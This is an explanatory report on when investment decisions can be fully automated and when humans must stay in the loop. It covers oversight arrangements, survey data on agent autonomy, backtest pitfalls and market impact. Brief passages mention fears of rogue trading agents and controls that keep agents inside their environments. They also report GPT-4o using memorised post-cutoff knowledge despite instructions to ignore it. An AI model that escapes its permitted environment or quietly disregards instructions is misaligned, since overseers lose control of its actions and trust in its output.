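# Human oversight of AI-driven investment decisions: when markets suit full automation and when humans must stay in the loop

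## What can be automated in an investment decision

An investment decision is a choice to buy, keep or sell an asset in the hope of a return. The asset may be a share, a bond, a building, a crypto token or a stake in a young company. People once made nearly all these choices. In the busiest markets, computer programs now buy and sell all day without a person approving any trade. Elsewhere, a person still decides on every purchase, often after months of talks, and uses artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to read documents and check figures.

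Human oversight means that people keep control of the work a machine does. They set its limits, approve its orders, watch what it does and stop it when it goes wrong. How much oversight an investment needs is an old question in automated trading, but it has become more pressing with language models, which are AI systems that work in text and code and can operate other software. Some of these models began placing trades for ordinary customers in 2026. In July 2026, *The Mills Review* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's regulator of financial firms' conduct, observed that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

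### One share purchase from start to finish

An investment decision has several steps, and a firm can automate any one of them and leave the rest to people. Suppose a fund is considering buying shares in a manufacturer at $50 each.

The fund first gathers the company's accounts, its past share prices, news and other analysts' research. A program can collect this overnight and summarise it for an analyst, who then does everything else by hand. Next, the fund forecasts the share price, for example that it will reach $51 within a month. An analyst may make this forecast by judgement, or a statistical model may produce it from thousands of past cases.

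How much to buy depends on the forecast, but also on how sure the forecaster is, what the fund already owns, how much cash it has and how large a loss it can bear. Software can weigh these factors and calculate a position, such as 10,000 shares, or a manager can choose the number.

The fund then sends the orders. Buying 10,000 shares at once could push the price up, which traders call market impact, so funds usually split the purchase into small pieces over the day. Execution algorithms do this splitting, and even managers who choose every share themselves may use them. Once the fund owns the shares, it monitors them, which can mean a person rereading the company's reports or a program that raises an alert when the price drops. The last step is selling, and a standing instruction to sell at $46 will do this automatically, even if a person handled every earlier step.

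Two funds could therefore buy the same share and both be described as "AI-driven" while automating opposite parts of the process. In one, a model makes the forecast and chooses the position size, and a trader phones the order to a broker. In the other, a manager decides to buy on a hunch, and software handles the purchase, monitoring and sale.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, treat the steps as a chain and ask what gets lost at each link. Their formula for the return over one period comes down to this:

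Net return = (holdings actually obtained × change in price) − fees − spread − market impact − delay − financing − costs peculiar to the trading venue

The spread is the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell. The formula starts from the holdings the fund obtained, which may differ from the ones it wanted. In a made-up example, the forecast for the manufacturer's share is exactly right and the price goes from $50 to $51. On paper, 10,000 shares earn $10,000. But the fund manages to buy only 8,000 before the price moves out of reach, and pays $50.27 on average because of delay, the spread and its own market impact. For similar reasons, it sells at an average of $50.90. Commissions come to $160. The profit is 8,000 × $0.63 − $160, or $4,880, a little under half of the profit on paper.

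So a machine that does one step very well may add little if another step is done poorly. In this example, a supervisor who checked only the forecasts would miss the entire loss.

Zhu and Cai also separate what a system can do from what its owner has authorised it to do. They count tool use as autonomy only if someone has delegated authority to the system and documented the delegation. A language model connected to a broker can send an order, but the connection does not show that the model trades safely, has any skill at investing, or may send the order without asking.

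### Who decides and who watches

In an AI-first decision, AI makes and carries out the choice, while people set limits on the AI and monitor it. In a human-first decision, a person makes the choice and AI supplies research, forecasts or checks. The fund above could use the same software to buy its shares either way.

The terms for human oversight describe where a person stands in relation to the machine's loop of observing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, the program proposes to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $50.30 and sends the order only after someone clicks to approve it. With a human on the loop, the program sends orders by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the trades or follows them as they happen, and the owner reads about them that evening or at the end of the month.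 Even then, people have chosen the program and decided how much money it can use.

A firm can mix these arrangements within one position. It might let a program trade freely up to $100,000 and require human approval above that, or require approval for every purchase but not for sales that cut a loss.

Having a person on the loop helps only if they can act in time. The response window is the time between a warning sign and the point at which a person can no longer prevent the loss. A supervisor who checks once a day has plenty of chances to sell a share that falls over three weeks, but is effectively out of the loop when a faulty program sends thousands of orders a minute. In that case, only automatic checks on the orders will help.

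Requiring approval makes a purchase human-first in practice only if the person has the time and knowledge to refuse, and sometimes does refuse. A trader who clears 300 proposals a day at a few seconds each is hardly making a decision on each one, even though no purchase happens without their agreement.

### Dawson's five levels

These definitions describe the possible arrangements but not which one suits which market. Ross Dawson, a futurist and strategy adviser, tried to match arrangements to markets in his *Framework*, a one-page chart with a short commentary published in December 2024. The chart has five levels, from AI-first at the top to human-first at the bottom, with a rating of how relevant each level is to five kinds of investing.

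| Level | Public equities | Real estate | Venture capital | Private equity | Hedge funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully algorithmic | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Algorithmic with oversight | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| AI-augmented processes | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| AI-enhanced analysis | High | High | High | High | High |
| Human-driven with AI support | High | High | High | High | High |

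Public equities are shares that anyone can buy on an exchange. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies. Private equity funds mostly buy established companies that are not listed on an exchange, or buy listed companies and delist them.

At the fully algorithmic level, programs trade at scale without a person involved in each decision. High-frequency trading is one of Dawson's examples. One level down, models still trade, but people monitor risk and market conditions. In AI-augmented processes, people begin to take over the decision, using the machine's signals, valuations and deal screening. At the two lowest levels, AI broadens the research or monitors a portfolio, and people hold the authority. Those two levels are hard to tell apart, and their ratings are identical.

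Dawson gives a reason for each rating. Real estate scores low on full automation because every property is different, sales are infrequent and standardised data are scarce. In venture capital, someone has to assess the founders, and young companies have little history for a model to learn from. Private equity deals involve negotiating with several parties at once. Shares and hedge funds score high because they have rich data and liquid markets, where investors can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much.

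In the commentary, Dawson turns these reasons into general conditions. AI-first decisions require good, readily available information and a consistent context. Liquidity helps greatly, as does equal access to the market that doesn't depend on human relationships. Human-first decisions suit situations with complexity, data that are limited or hard to interpret, long timeframes, unpredictable surroundings, high stakes, the involvement of other parties, or effects on people or society. Venture capital and private equity are also harder to automate because investors need relationships to hear about deals and to get into competitive ones. Dawson expects AI to eventually play some role in every investment decision.

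The conditions are plausible and worth testing, but the ratings rest on judgement. Dawson calls the framework "highly simplified", labelled the chart "Beta v1", and gives no returns, losses or error rates to support any rating. The ratings also measure relevance, so they do not rank the five levels against each other. Public equities score high on all five, so a manager of a share portfolio cannot use the ratings to choose between them.

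A larger difficulty is that the 25 cells contain only two patterns. Public equities and hedge funds share one set of ratings, and real estate, venture capital and private equity share another. The chart therefore separates liquid markets with plentiful data and open access from private markets that lack all three. Because these conditions always appear together, readers cannot tell from the chart which of them matter for automation. Markets that meet only some of the conditions would be more informative. Many corporate bonds, for example, have precisely documented terms but seldom trade, and a new crypto token may trade around the clock with almost no history. But Dawson leaves out bonds and currencies, two of the largest markets in the world.

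The hedge fund column doesn't match the others, because a hedge fund is a type of investor and the other columns are types of investment. Hedge funds buy shares, bonds, currencies and sometimes private loans. Dawson's "high" rating assumes that they stick to liquid markets. A fund that buys the debt of bankrupt companies would be much closer to private equity.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The best recent evidence on what firms let machines do in a market, as distinct from what machines could do, comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. It was published on 26 October 2026 and drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about AI agents (roughly, systems that work out their own next steps towards a goal and use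 other software to take them).

DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms it covered had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Also, 80% used agents to support decisions that people make. About 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and complete actions with little human involvement while they ran. These categories overlap because one firm can run several agents with different levels of autonomy.

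No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive acts such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, with 16% of firms already using them and 34% either using them or planning to.

These percentages represent few firms, since 2% of 105 is about two and 9% is about nine. The firms also reported on themselves, and many are not trading businesses, so the share among investment firms alone could well be higher. Some 86% of firms in the wider survey used AI, compared with 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warned that the respondents and the scope had changed between editions.

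Another survey found far more autonomy than the British one. CIO Dive reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found agents at 62% of financial firms in June 2026, and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, against 2% in the UK. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. If "autonomy" includes any action an agent takes within preset rules, the comparable British figure is 46%, which is not far from 58%. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary on a global survey, fits this reading. About 21% of firms in that survey had taken agents past the pilot stage, and Burges Salmon expects that most of them are financial technology companies whose products get more autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks.

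The British figures on supervision are less reassuring than those on autonomy. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, even though a human on the loop is by definition someone who monitors. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

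Algorithms have traded shares for decades. The regulators' figures of 2% and 9% seem at odds with this mostly because they count AI agents, not conventional trading algorithms. A conventional algorithm follows a procedure that people wrote and tested beforehand, such as splitting an order into 100 pieces, sending one every three minutes and never paying more than $50.30 a share. Even when a statistical model supplies the forecast, the program can take only a short, fixed list of actions. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps, which may include some that nobody thought to list. A bank can therefore run execution algorithms on every desk and truthfully report that it has no broadly autonomous agents.

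Much algorithmic trading automates only the sending of orders, after a person has chosen the stock and the amount. High-frequency traders and systematic funds also automate that choice, so their decisions are fully AI-first. The share of trading decided automatically is far from 2%.

According to a 凤凰网 article retelling a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026, the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund managers Citadel and Bridgewater all refuse to let AI decide trades by itself. Taken literally, this claim would be hard to reconcile with the computer-driven trading that firms of this kind have done for years. It more likely refers to newer AI based on language models, though the article does not specify what each firm counts as AI or as a decision.

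Executives' public accounts are consistent with that. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026, where speakers said that some Citadel teams had built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. Citadel still encourages its fundamental investors, who study individual companies, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but to form the investment case themselves. In the share purchase example, AI does much of the information gathering and helps test the forecast, while a person still chooses the position.

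Greg Bond, chief investment officer of Man Group, another hedge fund manager, warned at the same event of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to rely too heavily on AI output. A firm can then still have a human-first policy while its employees do little more than pass on the AI's output.

The trade press describes a similar pattern across the industry. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in one survey had generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders say that agents which trade are still a long way off, and point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in whether their jobs last, but others also worry about rogue agents. At the New York conference, Citadel's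 interim technology chief described strict controls to keep agents inside their designated environments, and a Bridgewater partner called the security and operational risks of autonomous agents an unresolved challenge.

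## Whether the data are good enough to learn from

Dawson's first condition for an AI-first decision is good, readily available information, and exchanges produce plenty of it. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in computer-driven investing, sorts market data partly by how often they change. Company accounts change every few months. Prices can arrive daily, every minute or every second, and the most detailed feeds record every order and trade. Some investors also use satellite images, social media posts and mobile phone signals.

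Most of this data doesn't help with most decisions. A model learns from past cases in which someone could have made a forecast and the result is now known. A US share that trades for six and a half hours a day has 23,400 one-second prices a day, or about 59 million in ten years. A model that forecasts the next second can use nearly all of them, but one that forecasts the return over the next year has only ten separate results from that share, however often the price is recorded.

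The outcomes also need to be independent and comparable. If 500 shares fall on the same morning because interest rates rose, the data record something closer to one event than 500. A share's behaviour in 1985 may be a poor guide to its behaviour now. Zhu and Cai warn against judging how much a model has learned by its size, because another decade of market history adds only a few independent crises.

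### How long it takes to show skill

Richard Grinold, a researcher in investment management, published a relation in 1989 that puts numbers on this:

Skill ratio = forecast correlation × √(number of independent bets per year)

Excess return is the return beyond what the risks taken would normally earn. The skill ratio is the average yearly excess return divided by its yearly volatility. The forecast correlation is the correlation between the scores a model gives to different shares and the returns those shares go on to earn. It is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) call it the information coefficient in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*.

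A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each bet wins or loses $1. A forecast with a correlation of 0.01 is then right 50.5% of the time, so the average bet earns one cent. Over 100,000 independent bets a year, the expected profit is $1,000. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many bets, so the standard deviation of the yearly profit is only about $316, the square root of 100,000. The skill ratio is therefore about 3.2.

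A much better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.1, is right 55% of the time. But with ten bets a year, the expected profit is $1 and the standard deviation is more than $3, so the ratio of expected profit to standard deviation is 0.32.

A standard test then shows how long it takes to tell skill from luck:

t = Sharpe ratio × √(years of results)

The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above cash, divided by the yearly volatility of that return. It equals the skill ratio if a fund has offset its exposure to the market and other common risks, so that its return comes only from skill. Researchers usually want t to be at least 2, which a worthless strategy reaches by luck about 2% of the time.

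| Forecast correlation | Independent bets a year | Skill ratio | Typical time to reach t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 3.2 | about 5 months |
| 0.05 | 250 | 0.79 | about 6 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | about 40 years |

These are typical times, and about half of the strategies with this much skill would need longer.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the results of the 100,000 bets have an average correlation of just 0.001 between any two, they are worth only about 990 independent bets. The skill ratio falls from 3.2 to 0.31, and the wait grows from five months to 40 years. Funds try to avoid this by hedging, for example by selling futures on a share index so that a fall in the whole market doesn't hit every bet at once, but they can hedge only the connections they know about.

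The same arithmetic determines how long it takes to notice that a strategy has stopped working. A supervisor on the loop could notice within months for the first strategy, but might watch the third for a whole career without finding out. Replacing the model with a person doesn't shorten the wait, since a manager who makes ten bets a year needs the same 40 years. When there are few bets, a firm can't tell from results alone whether the person or the machine decides better, so it has to judge the reasoning behind each choice.

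A high t also doesn't guarantee a profit. *LLMs for Time Series* (2024) tested a pretrained forecasting model on US shares over 15 years. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 3.17 before costs, which gives a t of about 12 and is very unlikely to be luck. With a trading cost of 3 basis points (0.03%) per trade, the Sharpe ratio fell to −1.49, because the gains from the patterns it found were smaller than the cost of trading on them.

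### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

The t test assumes that researchers tried only one strategy. In practice, they try many in backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have done on past data, and keep the best.

If a researcher uses ten years of data to test 1,000 strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero, luck will spread the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √10, or 0.32. About 23 of the strategies will pass the t test. The best will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above zero, a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, and many investors would be glad to own a fund with that record. To keep the chance of any false winner below 5%, the researcher would have to require a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over the ten years. These figures assume that the strategies are unrelated. A thousand small variations on one idea produce fewer lucky winners, because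 they tend to win and lose together.

The general name for this error is overfitting, in which a model or researcher fits the accidents of past data along with any lasting pattern. AI makes overfitting easier because it makes it easier to try many things. Yu and colleagues survey programs that build trading formulas from prices, volumes and accounts, test them, keep the best scorers and modify those to make the next batch. They treat each formula's score as its true usefulness plus noise, so the program partly selects for noise in every round. Zhu and Cai point out that in a language-model system, the search also covers prompts, the roles given to different agents, how much each agent remembers, the random seed, and the choice of assets and dates. A paper may describe only the final system without listing the hundreds of versions that came before it.

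Holding back some data for a final test helps only if nobody uses that test to choose between versions. If people check it repeatedly while revising, it becomes part of the search for a good version. A log of every attempt is less convenient but more useful, because a reader can judge how impressive the best version's result is given how many were tried.

Some of the patterns that researchers find this way are real. Zhu and Cai compare two large attempts to reproduce published patterns in share returns. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 patterns and found that most failed the usual statistical test, while Chen and Zimmermann (2022) reproduced nearly all of the 319 they examined. The projects used different definitions, samples and thresholds, and a pattern that depends on such choices, such as how to treat the smallest companies, is hardly a safe basis for automatic trading.

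### Backtests that use the future

Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time. Suppose a company publishes its accounts for January to March in mid-May. A database may file them under 31 March, which would let a backtest trade in April on numbers that no investor had yet.

Look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not yet available at the time of a forecast, can make a strategy with no excess return appear to earn a large one. Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the errors in analysts' forecasts. A trading strategy based on the predictions earned an excess return of 1.54% a month, which compounds to about 20% a year. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced the result to look-ahead bias. When they removed the bias,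 the excess return disappeared, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. Simple linear models forecast as accurately as the machine-learning models and earned higher trading profits. The journal that published the original article has since issued an expression of concern about it.

The original strategy had a t-statistic of 5.84, far above the usual threshold of 2. This test measures how likely a result is to be luck, so a high score doesn't rule out that the model did well because its training data included the outcomes it was predicting.

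Swedroe (2026) describes a similar case in *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*. A 2023 study in a leading journal reported that machine learning could pick mutual funds with an excess return of 2.4% a year after all costs. Two years later, other researchers found that a coding error had given the algorithms access to future information. In both cases, the error got past the authors and the journal's reviewers. A supervisor at an investment firm who sees only the finished backtest has little chance of catching such an error.

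Look-ahead can also enter through the choice of which patterns to test. *Real Time ML* (2024), a working paper later published in a journal (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), points out that many studies feed their models patterns that other researchers had already found to predict returns. An investor in 1995 could not have known to use a pattern first published in 2005. The paper instead starts from more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from items in company accounts, so that hindsight has less influence on which signals are tested.

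Survivorship bias works in a similar way. Suppose that 100 crypto tokens start trading, 60 double in price and 40 go to zero. Someone who bought equal amounts of all of them made 20%. But an exchange's current data feed may list only the 60 survivors, and a backtest on those shows a gain of 100%. Share databases have the same problem if they leave out delisted companies. Zhu and Cai also cite research that found extensive wash trading on less regulated crypto exchanges, where traders deal with themselves to inflate the reported volume. A model trained on those data may treat the manipulated volume as real demand.

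### Markets that change

Correct data can still go out of date. Interest rates, regulations and trading systems change, and so do the other investors. When enough people trade on a pattern, they move the price sooner and use up the profit. McLean and Pontiff (2016), whom Zhu and Cai cite, found that published return patterns weakened after the period originally studied, and especially after publication. Overfitting probably explains some of the first drop, while the extra drop after publication is consistent with investors trading on the research.

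Language models seem to be going through the same cycle. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) found that GPT models could predict from news headlines whether a share would rise or fall, and that the signal weakened as more people used the technology.

The 40-year wait is worse than it looks because no market stays the same for 40 years. A strategy that can be tested in five months has an advantage, since all its evidence can come from current conditions and the firm can retrain it when they change. But a hundred thousand bets made during a calm spring contain almost no information about a crash, however well they pass the t test. The firm can use such data to show that a model works on ordinary days, but it still needs some other protection against unusual ones.

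### Language models that remember past prices

A backtest of a language model can include information from the future even when the researcher gives the model only documents from before the trade, because the model's training text described what happened next. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative, and its hindsight would look like foresight in a backtest.

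To measure how much a model has memorized, researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on thousands of past days, giving it only the date. Its answers were off by an average of 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.87% for days after it.

Telling the model to forget did not work reliably. In one test, researchers used GPT-4o's standing instructions to tell it to use nothing from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the question, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and did worse on the rest. This doesn't show that it had set the knowledge aside, because it may have been imitating a model that lacked it.

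Removing names and dates did not work either. GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time from transcripts of earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates taken out. It recognised 66% of the calls from large companies and 31% of those from small ones.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that no backtest within a language model's training period can measure its forecasting skill, because a correct answer could come from either skill or memory. GPT-4o's errors in recalling share prices were more than twice as large for the smallest companies as for the biggest. Backtests of language models are therefore least trustworthy for the famous, heavily traded shares that have the most data and best suit automation.

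Researchers have since proposed a partial check, described in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). They ask the model whether it recalls which way an outcome went, then test whether its forecasts are more accurate in the cases it probably recalls. If they are, some of the apparent skill is memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would accept a positive result as evidence of memory, but they would not accept a negative result as ruling it out, since a different prompt might still bring the memory out.

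The clean alternative is to test the model only on events after its training cutoff, but this leaves little data. With half a year of results, a strategy needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach a t-statistic of 2. By the time a longer record exists, the firm will often have moved to a newer model with a later cutoff.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of models, each on text published up to the end of a given year from 2013 to 2024. They used the December 2013 model to process financial news from 2014, the December 2014 model for news from 2015, and so on up to May 2020. They then used the models' numerical representations of the news to form a portfolio of shares for the following month. The portfolios from their larger models had Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5, close to those from models trained on the full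 period. A smaller model from earlier researchers, also trained only on past text, reached about 0.7.

Sharpe ratios of 1.0 to 1.5 over a little more than six years give a t-statistic of roughly 2.5 to 3.8. This is good evidence that language models can find useful information in news without knowing the future. It is weaker evidence of profit, because the formula for the portfolio's return does not include trading costs. Kelly and colleagues also note that they used one set of news data and one way of building portfolios.

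How much memory inflates results seems to depend on the task. *DatedGPT* (2026) tested several families of models as judges of news sentiment and found that knowledge of the future usually helped. It raised the Sharpe ratio only from 3.37 to 3.52 for the main model from Kelly and colleagues, but from 0.86 to 1.46 for a version they had further trained to follow instructions. A firm therefore can't reliably correct a contaminated backtest by applying a standard discount.

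### Appraised buildings and rare successes

Despite these faults, exchange prices have the great merit of recording actual trades. Most buildings and private companies go years without a sale, and their recorded values between sales are estimates.

An appraiser usually starts from the previous valuation and adjusts it cautiously. Suppose each quarter's appraisal moves 40% of the way from the last figure to the price the building would fetch. If that price drops from $10 million to $8 million and stays there, the next three appraisals are $9.2 million, $8.72 million and $8.43 million. After nine months, the owner's records show only about four fifths of the loss.

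This smoothing can mislead a model in two ways. First, it makes the building look like a much safer investment than it is. If true returns are independent from quarter to quarter, smoothing of this strength halves the measured quarterly volatility but leaves the average return unchanged, so the Sharpe ratio doubles. Second, it makes values look easy to predict. Each quarter's appraised return now has a correlation of 0.6 with the one before, and a model will quickly find this pattern. A forecast correlation of 0.6 would be extremely valuable for shares, but it is worth very little here because the model is predicting appraisals, and nobody can buy or sell the building at the appraised value. Corporate bonds that seldom trade can cause the same problems when a database fills the gaps with estimates or old prices.

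Venture capital has real outcomes, but they are rare and slow to arrive. Suppose that one start-up in 20 becomes a big success, and that a skilled investor, human or machine, can raise this to one in ten. Over 30 investments, a skilled fund would average three successes and an unskilled one 1.5, but about 19% of unskilled funds would get three or more by luck. It would typically take about 76 investments to tell the two apart with a t-statistic of 2, and each might take up to ten years to succeed or fail.

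A model can learn from thousands of start-ups that other investors backed, as well as from one fund's own history. This gives it more examples, but fewer independent ones than the count suggests, because start-ups funded in the same boom tend to rise and fall together. Records of failed companies are often patchy, which brings back survivorship bias. Past start-ups are also a weak guide to new ones. An internet retailer founded in 1999 and an AI company founded in 2026 have different costs, customers and investors, and by the time the AI company's outcome is known, the market for start-ups will have changed again.

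### Whether AI has earned lasting excess returns

Shares and crypto avoid most of the difficulties with appraisals and rare outcomes, so evidence of lasting skill should be easiest to find there. Zhu and Cai reviewed the public research on both markets up to 31 August 2026. They required the excess return to survive costs and independent or forward-looking tests, hold up in different market conditions, and remain positive at a stated amount of capital.

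Zhu and Cai find strong evidence that AI has improved at extracting information from text and, in some studies, at forecasting returns in historical data. The evidence that those forecasts would have made money after costs is meaningful but varies a lot between studies. Forward-looking tests, including tests of language models, are becoming more common, but their results are mixed. Independently audited records of real-money trading across different market conditions and amounts of capital are scarce. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) find that hedge funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds at first, but their lead shrank over time, even for the early adopters. Zhu and Cai conclude that public evidence does not show that any general type of AI system earns lasting excess returns.

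They add that insufficient evidence is not the same as negative evidence. A trading firm may have excellent data, careful execution and a long profitable record that it can't publish without helping its competitors. And if a cheap public method did beat the market, enough people would copy it to remove the profit, so the best evidence may never become public.

This argument is fair, but secret results can't support public claims about a type of AI, and firms choose which results to disclose. The fastest strategies could produce convincing evidence within months, but their owners have the most reason to keep quiet, so outside investors mostly see products with shorter or less certain records. Zhu and Cai suggest asking how much of a product's return came from the market's general rise, known investment styles, borrowed money, omitted costs and a well-chosen start date before crediting the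 AI with the rest.

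## How liquidity and speed decide who can act

The fund that bought shares in the manufacturer had a perfect forecast but lost more than half the resulting profit in executing its trades. Such losses depend largely on the size of the order and the liquidity of the market.

### The order book and market impact

Exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy the manufacturer's share is $49.99, and sellers are offering 500 shares at $50.01, 800 at $50.02 and 1,200 at $50.03. The spread is two cents. A fund that wants 2,000 shares immediately buys the first 500, the next 800 and 700 of those at $50.03, paying an average of $50.021. It could instead offer $49.99 and wait, but it might never get the shares.

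The cheapest share on offer now costs $50.03, until other sellers offer shares for less. Many of those sellers are market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They often raise their prices when they notice steady buying, so a large purchase moves the price even if the fund splits it into small orders.

Researchers have found a simple rule for the average size of this effect:

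Market impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose a fund buys $1 million of a share that trades $100 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. The order is 1% of the day's volume, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the price moves by about 0.1 times the volatility, or 0.2%. If the fund instead buys $1 million of a crypto token that trades $4 million a day with a volatility of 10%, the order is a quarter of the day's volume, and the price moves by about half the volatility, or 5%.

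These are the price moves by the end of the order. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) notes that the price also follows a square-root curve while the order is in progress, so the extra cost of the average purchase is about two thirds of the final move. That is $1,300 for the share and $33,000 for the token.

The rule also limits how much a fund can profitably invest on a good forecast. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a price will rise by 0.5%. Ignoring fees and the cost of selling, the most profitable order in the share is $6.25 million, which earns about $10,400. In the token, it is $10,000, which earns about $17, hardly enough to pay a person to approve the trade.

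Actual trading costs vary by strategy. Zhu and Cai cite Novy-Marx and Velikov (2016), who found that costs hurt frequently traded strategies most, and Frazzini and colleagues (2018), who used records of real institutional trades and found lower costs than several pessimistic estimates.

### How far to trust the square-root rule

The evidence for the square root is unusually good for finance. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tracked individual trading accounts in every liquid share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for almost eight years. They measured the power to which order size should be raised to predict price impact, which is 0.5 for a square root. The average over 2,299 measurements was 0.489. A simulation in which the true power was exactly 0.5 gave the same average and nearly the same spread, so the small shortfall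 probably comes from the measurement method.

The rule seems to hold in other markets too. *Market Impact* (2022), a review, cites research that found it in Bitcoin. The rule's cause is still in dispute.

The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. The full formula multiplies the result by a constant, which the examples above assume is 1. Sato and Kanazawa found an average constant of 0.84 across shares but 1.50 across individual traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), a study of Apple shares, found 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. The $1 million share order could therefore move the price by 0.07% to 0.3%.

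The rule also fails for very small and very large orders. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million institutional orders for US shares. The square-root rule fitted well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume. For somewhat smaller orders, impact was closer to proportional to size. Above 10%, the measured impact levelled off or even fell, most likely because investors buy more when the price happens to be dropping. The token order, at 25% of daily volume, is well outside the range where the rule fits, so the 5% is only a rough guess. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the rule assumes normal trading conditions and an order that is neither very fast nor very slow.

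Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to the net total of all investors' large orders. If four funds with similar models each buy $1 million of the share on the same day, the price rises by about 0.4%, twice what each fund expected.

Finally, the rule describes averages, and a trader can't tell from a single purchase whether it went well. In the same data, the best-fitting formula explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price moves, because most of a day's price movement has nothing to do with any one order.

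### How an algorithm splits an order

A fund that spreads a purchase over the day has less impact at each moment, but the price may rise while it waits. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. Their method chooses the schedule that minimises

expected cost + risk aversion × variance of the cost

Risk aversion is a number the investor chooses. At zero, only the average cost matters, and the best schedule in the basic model spreads trading evenly over the available time. A higher number shifts more of the trading towards the start.

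Suppose the fund has four hours to buy 10,000 shares and buys a batch at the start of each hour. Every 1,000 shares in a batch raises the price of the whole batch by one cent, and the price then drifts at random by about 40 cents an hour.

| Shares bought each hour | Expected impact cost | Typical gain or loss from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000, then none | $1,000 | $0 |
| 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 | $300 | about $2,700 |
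| 2,500, 2,500, 2,500, 2,500 | $250 | about $3,700 |

Moving from equal purchases to the front-loaded schedule costs $50 more on average and cuts the risk by more than a quarter. Almgren and Chriss show that, in general, a small change from the cheapest schedule removes a lot of risk for little money. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) found the same pattern in a simulated market, where the most front-loaded of several five-day schedules had the highest cost and the least uncertainty.

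Trading slowly probably helps less than the model predicts. In the model, slower trading always has less impact, but Bouchaud and colleagues report that an order executed at 1% of market volume has essentially the same impact as an order of the same size executed at 0.1%, which takes ten times as long. If so, a fund gains a lot by not buying everything at once, but may gain little by stretching a purchase from one day to ten.

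Execution algorithms follow schedules like these and adjust them as they trade, for example by buying more when many sellers appear. Some newer algorithms, such as the one in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), learn their schedules by trial and error.

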